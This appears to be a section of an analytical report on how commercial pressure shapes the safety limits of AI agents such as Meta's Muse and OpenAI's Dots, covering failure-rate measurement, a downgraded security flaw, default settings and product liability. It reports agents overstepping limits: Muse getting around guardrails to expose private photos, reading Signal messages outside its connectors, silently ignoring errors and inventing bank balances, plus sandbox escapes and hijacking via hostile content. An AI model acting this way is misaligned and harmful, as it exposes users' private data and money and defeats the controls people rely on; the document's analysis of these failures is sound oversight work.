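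Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of actions, and providers hold both. Meta has announced how many people use Muse but apparently not how often it does something they didn't want. Benchmarks such as Gray Swan's measure how models respond to chosen attacks. They are useful for comparing models but don't show how many attacks customers face.

OpenAI has taken a promising step by letting outside organisations work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors of the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. It is not yet known whether they will publish failure rates for consumer products such as Dots.

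Even with full access, assessors couldn't find the rate of harmful actions by checking actions at random. If 50 of a day's 500 million actions are harmful, a random sample of one million would contain an average of 0.1 harmful actions. A better method is to plant harmless imitations of attacks in test accounts and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 80 of 100, and reviewers confirm 40 real cases among the day's alerts, the true number is probably close to 40 ÷ 0.8, or 50.

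The planted attacks would have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when attackers keep changing their methods. Someone would also have to confirm the 40 real cases, so with a Confidential VM, the affected users would have to notice the alert and agree to share what their assistant had done.

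## How commercial pressure weakens and sometimes strengthens the limits

Providers know how often their assistants fail, but outsiders mostly don't. A provider can therefore loosen a limit without anyone else being able to check whether the change was safe. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because an assistant is easier to sell if it asks for permission less often and can access more.

A common worry is that competition and revenue lead providers to loosen limits faster than the evidence of safety allows. Proving this in a particular case requires showing that the provider loosened a limit, lacked good evidence that the change was safe, and acted for commercial reasons. The motive is the hardest to show, since a provider might drop the same approval prompt to please customers or because nobody reads it.

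Commercial pressure can affect the limits through launch dates, default settings, the removal of steps that annoy users, and business models that reward more access or more purchases. Muse is the best case because reporters have seen many of Meta's internal posts. The same exposure also makes Meta look worse than companies whose internal posts remain private.

### Muse's launch date

Meta delayed Muse once, in April, to make it more secure, according to *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026). Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the extra work had let Muse "cross the threshold" of the company's minimum standards for safety, security, privacy and performance. He also said that nobody could promise an agent would never make a mistake.

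Employees were still reporting failures in the week of the launch. Some posts described Muse uploading sensitive information without permission. In one case, the agent was asked to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. An employee who wanted Muse to watch for tickets found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. Others had good experiences, including an employee who called Muse "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia because it had been so useful in arranging the trip. Meta did not immediately comment on the specific incidents, and it launched Muse in the United States on 8 September.

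An agent getting around its guardrails is a serious fault to find in launch week, but these posts don't prove that Meta launched too early. Internal testing is supposed to turn up faults, and Meta may have fixed some before they reached customers. Meta doesn't appear to have published the threshold Shah mentioned, so outsiders can't check whether Muse passed it.

The virtual machine escapes are better evidence that the launch date affected the repairs. Meta's engineers began their wider security effort less than two weeks before the launch and finished it afterwards. Koebler's anonymous source at Meta felt that managers wanted fixes as quickly as possible without delaying the launch. Koebler adds that such a push is not necessarily unusual before a major product launch. In an internal post on 18 September, Meta executives attributed the work to a spike in reported escapes and greater awareness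 of the risks from agents.

The launch date seems to have been flexible in April and much less so by September. One possible reason is that a second delay would have been more embarrassing than the first, because Mark Zuckerberg had by then promised everyone an "exceptionally capable personal agent" in a 6,500-word essay (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

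Finishing repairs after launch is especially risky when a product grows quickly. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. By late September, about 700,000 people were using it each day, ten times as many as 11 days earlier, according to 东方财富网's *AI安全漏洞潮蔓延* (2026). At that pace, daily users double about every 3.3 days, so a flaw left open for another week exposes more than four times as many people.

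### The flaw that Meta downgraded

On 25 September, The Information reported on an internal Meta document about another flaw, which an outside researcher had found through the bug bounty programme. An attacker could have used it to get into a user's virtual machine and reach the emails and files there. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of its five severity levels, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). Meta typically uses that level for incidents with significant impact.

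东方财富网 reports that, according to a Meta spokesperson, the company later lowered the rating to SEV-3. Meta's explanation is that the attack works only if the user chooses "Allow" in a security pop-up, which can appear after Muse summarises hostile material or the user follows a malicious link. Meta also said it would add a more prominent warning when Muse detects that the user is about to connect to a malicious site.

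Rating a flaw lower because the victim has to act first is ordinary practice. Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which much of the software industry uses, a typical remote flaw that lets an attacker read and change all of a victim's data scores 9.1 out of 10. If the victim has to click something first, the score drops to 8.1 and the rating from "critical" to "high". Meta's change of one level is about the same size.

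Meta's reasoning is weakest in how much protection it assumes a click provides. Most of Anthropic's professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and Meta's customers include many people with less technical knowledge. A pop-up that most people would accept shouldn't reduce a rating by much. Meta may have data on how often people choose "Allow" on this pop-up, and publishing the figure would help settle whether the lower rating was reasonable.

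The repair also leaves users to decide whether to connect to a suspicious site. The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that Meta had already made the warnings significantly more prominent. But if Muse can recognise a malicious site, it could refuse to connect. Presumably Meta wants to avoid blocking good sites by mistake. That is a fair concern, because a wrongly blocked guesthouse loses a booking and the parent trying to make it gets annoyed. But a warning hurts Meta's business less than a block does, and users who click through it bear the harm.

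The case is better evidence of the kind of repair a company prefers when its product is growing tenfold in 11 days than of why Meta lowered the rating. The downgrade has a plausible technical explanation, and Meta strengthened a safeguard afterwards, so the evidence does not establish that Meta was protecting its launch.

### Default settings

Many customers never change a default, so a provider can loosen their limits without persuading them. After a Meta employee complained that Muse had read a Signal message, Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, and reproduced the behavior on an Android phone and an Apple laptop. Paul (2026) explains in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* that Muse bypassed Meta's own connector tool and used permissions from its initial setup to get the text.

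This confirms that the employee's experience wasn't limited to an internal test version. It also weakens Meta's assurance that people have full control over which apps they connect. A parent who doesn't see Signal in the list of connectors would reasonably conclude that Muse can't read Signal. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. That may be true of each permission, but the parent grants notification access before knowing what Muse will use it for.

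Broad permissions at setup have a commercial advantage because they make the assistant useful on the first day. A reminder to answer a sister's message, for example, is impressive if the user welcomes it. Muse could instead ask for notification access the first time a task needs it, and name the apps involved. Some users would then refuse access or never get round to granting it, and Muse would seem less clever to them.

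A default setting can affect how many people supply training data. Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. Suppose 10 million people use an assistant and 5% of them ever change this kind of setting. If training is on by default, 9.5 million people supply data, compared with 500,000 if it's off by default and the same 5% turn it on. That is 19 times as many contributors from equally attentive users. Letting people opt out is better than giving them no choice, but Meta's default is hard to explain except by the value of the data.

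OpenAI has also changed a default. When it launched Dots in September, Enterprise customers could try the beta only if an administrator switched it on, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). By early December, Dots were on by default for those customers. Administrators can presumably still turn them off, but Dots now stay on if an administrator does nothing.

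### Steps that annoy users

Security measures often interrupt users, and companies track interruptions carefully because customers abandon products that have too many. Paul reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, posted before the launch that Muse kept logging him out, sometimes several times within a few minutes. This was probably just a bug, but one quick way to stop such complaints is to make logins last longer, which also makes a stolen login more useful to a thief. Patrick Wardle's attack on the Mac app, for example, worked by capturing the token that controls a user's Muse.

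The same tension affects how persistent an assistant should be. The employee whose ticket monitoring stopped after 15 minutes wanted Muse to keep trying, but when a user asked about the birthday toys, the agent kept trying and got around a guardrail. Training a model to give up less easily may fix the first problem and cause more of the second.

Anthropic has removed more steps than most companies. It replaced many of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated reviewer after users approved 93% of requests, and it moved part of Cowork out of its virtual machine because the original design was fragile. Both changes made the products more pleasant to use. Anthropic gave a safety argument for each change and published data supporting the automated reviewer, which makes its decisions much easier to assess than Meta's.

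### Fees, purchases and return visits

Muse is part of Meta's effort to earn revenue beyond advertising, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent*. Meta plans to charge a transaction fee, which it would lose whenever a user abandons a purchase at an approval prompt.

The interests of a provider and its users can diverge, as an example with partly invented numbers shows. Suppose 2.5 million people each start one $200 purchase a month, 1% of the purchases are mistakes, and the provider earns a 2% fee. With a prompt before each purchase, users catch 17% of the mistakes, the same rate as Anthropic's testers early in a session, but they also abandon 5% of the purchases they wanted.

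| Per month | No prompt | A prompt before each purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Completed purchases | 2,500,000 | 2,372,000 |
| Mistaken purchases | 25,000 | 20,750 |
| Provider's fees | $10.00 million | $9.49 million |
| Users' losses from mistakes | $5.00 million | $4.15 million |

The prompt saves users $850,000 and costs the provider about $510,000 in fees. Users also lose about $250,000 by giving up on things they wanted, at $2 each, but they are still better off with the prompt. The provider is better off without it unless it has to pay for at least 60% of the mistakes. Good returns, like those Muse offers through Link, would reduce users' losses and so weaken the case for the prompt.

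Meta hasn't acted on this incentive by dropping the approval step. Muse still normally asks the user for approval before a purchase, and the fee is only planned. The pressure would be greater once Meta depended on the income, and would probably show up in small design choices, such as how prominent the "Refuse" button is.

There is stronger evidence that the wish to keep users coming back has already affected what Muse does. A member of Meta's AI team blamed the invented bank balances on built-in prompts meant to engage users, which encouraged Muse to message them even when it had nothing useful to report.

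Access to a user's accounts has commercial value. An assistant connected to a parent's mail and calendar can help more often, and its provider has more to lose if the parent switches to a rival. The mailbox may also reveal that the family needs a hotel, and the provider could earn a fee on the booking.

### How Dots spread to cheaper plans

OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Muse, initially for its Pro and Business Premium plans. Nine weeks later it opened them to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. The timing is consistent with a response to Meta but isn't strong evidence of one, because OpenAI announced Dots at its annual developer conference, where it would have wanted something to announce anyway.

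A staged release can improve safety, because starting with fewer users limits the damage from early faults and produces evidence about how often they occur. Suppose 100,000 people on the expensive plans give their Dots five tasks a day for 60 days, and none of those 30 million tasks ends in a serious failure. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is no higher than about three in 30 million, or one in 10 million. If 10 million Plus subscribers then use their Dots at the same rate, they'll assign 50 million tasks a day, and a failure rate consistent with the earlier record could still mean about five serious failures a day.

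The record would also count only failures that somebody noticed, and people who pay for the most expensive plans are likely to be more experienced than other users. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a failure rate for Dots from either group. It may have good internal evidence that the wider release was safe, but its customers have to trust that it does.

Between the two releases OpenAI added a safeguard, ChatGPT Wallet, but the company doesn't intend to keep the wallet's fingerprint check for every purchase. Steele quotes OpenAI as expecting that users will eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" after setting spending limits, categories or time periods. OpenAI says it would pair this with stronger safeguards, including biometric checks and clear records of what the user authorised.

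Delegated buying would remove an approval prompt, but it could still be safer. If the parent approves each grocery order with a fingerprint, only the parent's attention limits the total. If the parent instead authorises up to $300 a month at two supermarkets, and the payment network enforces this, a hijacked Dot can waste at most $300 a month, and only on groceries. However, a default limit of $5,000 across all categories would protect almost nobody, and a limit that only the model applies could fail when Dot is hijacked.

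### Whether better safeguards explain the changes

Providers explain looser limits more favourably, saying that the safeguards behind them have improved. If code runs in a virtual machine that can't reach the family's files, a parent can reasonably let an assistant run it without asking permission. Removing permission prompts that nobody reads also does little harm.

Claude Code's auto mode is the best evidence for this explanation. It blocked many more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers refused, so it is probably safer for most users even though it interrupts them less. Anthropic also gains commercially, but that doesn't rule out a safety benefit.

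The published evidence was weaker when Anthropic extended auto mode to most of its other Claude apps, because the figures were about programming. Dangerous shell commands have recognisable forms, whereas an email that harms a friendship may look like any other email. Anthropic had direct evidence when it first loosened a limit, but this time it assumed that the evidence would carry over. Perhaps it had other tests that it didn't publish.

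The favourable explanation fits Muse less well. Meta built strong safeguards, and its executives have a sound argument against constant prompts. But the permissions that let Muse read Signal messages bypassed the connector controls instead of relying on improved ones. A better virtual machine also doesn't justify training on conversations by default.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The two explanations predict different behaviour in some circumstances.

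| What to check | If better safeguards drive the change | If commercial pressure drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | They come before the change and cover the same product | They come later, or cover a different product |
| What replaces a lost prompt | A limit that software enforces | A warning, or nothing |
| Response to bad results | The provider restores the old limit | The provider keeps the looser one |
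| Timing | Changes follow improvements in the safeguards | Changes follow rivals' launches |

Cases where safety and revenue conflict are the most informative about a provider's priorities. Any sensible provider would adopt a change that made its assistant both safer and more profitable, so researchers can't infer its priorities from that choice. They would need to count how many of the changes that raised both revenue and overreach the provider kept.

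Providers could supply this evidence quite easily, because they already try new versions on small groups of users before a general release. For each trial, they could record how often the assistant overreached, how much users spent, and whether the company kept the change. If an outside assessor found 20 trials in which both spending and overreach rose, and the company had rejected 18 of those changes, the worry about commercial pressure would look exaggerated. If the company had instead kept 18 of them, the favourable explanation would be very hard to defend.

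It would also help if OpenAI announced, before allowing fully delegated purchases, the failure rate that Dots must stay below and who will measure it. Shah's threshold for Muse may have been demanding, but an unpublished threshold can't reassure anyone, because the company could relax it as the launch approaches.

There is good support for the claim that providers often widen access before they have published evidence about the particular product and users involved. Where they have published such evidence, it is mostly about programming. The stronger claim that providers generally put revenue ahead of safety hasn't yet been proven.

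### Safety as a selling point

Some commercial pressure strengthens the limits. Ortutay reports that Meta stressed safety and privacy when it launched Muse, and the April delay shows that it would make some sacrifice for them. Paul reports that Zuckerberg has argued against industry-wide AI safety standards on the grounds that companies already have reasons to build safe products, because they want to earn consumers' trust and avoid legal risks.

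Customers can reward a safe company with their trust only if they can tell which company is safe. A parent can see within a minute whether an assistant finds a good hotel, but can't see whether its virtual machine has a flaw. The parent can compare only the companies' advertising, and "runs on a secure virtual machine" was equally true of Muse before and after Meta fixed the escapes.

Muse's growth suggests that customers react only weakly to bad news. Between late September and 21 October, the public learned about the downgraded flaw, the virtual machine escapes and the exposed shared chats. Over the same weeks, daily users rose from about 700,000 to roughly 2.5 million. Growth might have been faster without the bad news, and Meta was promoting Muse to the more than 3.6 billion people who use its other services, but these figures offer little evidence that customers punished Meta.

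Businesses are probably a better source of pressure than families, because they employ people who can inspect a product and reject it. Privacy may also sell better than security, since customers can understand a promise that "nobody at the company can read this." Meta evidently thinks so, since it announced the Confidential VM before the product was ready for release.

Employees can sometimes get a company to change course when customers can't. Meta ran an internal experiment in which human contractors handled calls for Muse, and it rolled the experiment back after employees raised privacy concerns, according to TechSpot. By November, Reuters had reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about Muse doing things people didn't want, many from a group where staff report problems to Muse's developers. Roberts called the examples that Reuters raised "isolated incidents" and said Meta had already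 addressed many of them. Meta deserves credit for having the group, even though it also led to the bad publicity.

### The model that OpenAI held back

The strongest evidence against the worry that commercial pressure weakens the limits is a decision OpenAI made on 28 September, a day before it launched Dots. The company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns about its behaviour in testing. TechSpot reports that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions.

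Customers want persistence, but OpenAI gave up a more persistent model while Muse was getting a lot of attention. OpenAI could easily have released the model and relied on approval prompts and the cloud computer to limit the damage. Anthropic made a similar choice in April when it held back Claude Mythos Preview.

Holding back the model hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because Dots could run on the existing GPT-6 Astra. A company with no adequate older model would face a harder choice. Holding back a model also doesn't tighten the product itself. OpenAI kept the launch of Dots on schedule and kept the broad access that makes an unauthorised action harmful.

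The GPT-4o episodes suggest why it's better to make such a decision before release. OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra without taking anything away from its customers, but thousands of people who had used GPT-4o campaigned to keep it. A provider that expects protests if it withdraws a model has a commercial reason to be careful about releasing one.

### Shops, airlines and Apple

Other companies can limit an assistant regardless of what its provider wants. Almost immediately after Muse launched, Amazon blocked it from shopping on its site, saying the agent didn't identify itself properly. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. In November, United Airlines announced restrictions on agents, covering both its own sites and access through travel agencies and fare comparison services, according to Steele. Some banks have also begun blocking agents.

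A ban like this is a real containment measure. Like Google's limits on a Gmail token, it is enforced on servers the assistant's provider doesn't control. If the parent's bank refuses all agents, a hijacked assistant can't move the family's savings through the bank's website.

Amazon's motives for banning shopping agents are mixed. It sells advertising to companies that want shoppers to notice their products, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle doesn't look at advertisements. A ban is therefore not necessarily evidence that agents are unsafe. It also blocks careful and careless agents alike, which gives providers little reason to make theirs careful. A retailer that admitted only agents with an enforced spending limit and a clear identity would create a much better incentive.

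Bans might even weaken containment elsewhere. A site can most easily block agents that announce themselves or connect from a known cloud service. An assistant that works through the browser on a user's own laptop looks much more like the user. If too many sites block assistants that run in the cloud, users may let their assistants onto their laptops, where there is more to damage. It's not clear that this has happened yet, but Muse and Dots can already work on a user's own computer. OpenAI is also trying persuasion. It published a guide for businesses alongside ChatGPT Wallet, partly to secure access for agents.

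Apple's position is different because it controls the operating system. In November it changed that system to give people more control over how agents use their data, after the columnist Jason Aten accused Muse of reading his private messages on a Mac. His complaint may have led to a limit that applies to every agent on a Mac. Paul notes that agents pose new challenges for Apple and Google, which manage the permissions on people's devices. Apple can help Muse's users without Meta's agreement, and it has a commercial reason to, since it has long advertised the privacy of its devices.

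### Who pays for an assistant's mistakes

Zuckerberg also argued that legal risk makes companies careful. Meta's terms of service reduce that risk by holding users responsible for what the agent does, and Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes. If the terms hold up in court, the parent would pay for a wrong booking even if a fault in Muse caused it. In the earlier example, a prompt was worth keeping only if the provider bore at least about 60% of the losses from mistaken purchases, and terms like these push its share towards zero.

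The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers damage has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the company was careless. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

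The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, which fit an assistant's likely mistakes rather unevenly.

| What the assistant does | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Deletes the only copy of the family's photographs | Covered, as destruction of data that the family doesn't use for work |
| Contributes to a psychological illness that a doctor recognises | Covered, as personal injury |
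| Books a non-refundable hotel for the wrong dates | Not covered, because the loss is purely financial |
| Sends passport numbers to a thief | Not covered as a breach of privacy alone, though data protection law may allow a claim |

The directive gives providers a strong reason to prevent permanent deletion but a much weaker one to prevent bad purchases or leaks, even though shopping and email are the main uses of these products. Consumer and data protection laws partly make up for this, but a family that loses $300 on a hotel is unlikely to sue under them.

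Liability could also encourage the wrong safeguards. Under the directive, a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A provider might hope that a parent who tapped "Allow" would count as partly at fault, and so add prompts that protect the company in court without protecting the family. Courts could discourage this by considering whether an ordinary customer would have understood the prompt.

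The directive may do more good through its rules on evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence to someone with a plausible claim, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This could force providers to disclose some of the failure records they now keep private.

Meta's user figures for Muse cover only the United States and Canada, so the directive won't affect Muse much until Meta sells it in Europe. OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide a week before the directive applies, but this timing gives OpenAI little lasting protection. A substantial modification to software after 9 December can count as a new product, and OpenAI will surely keep changing Dots.
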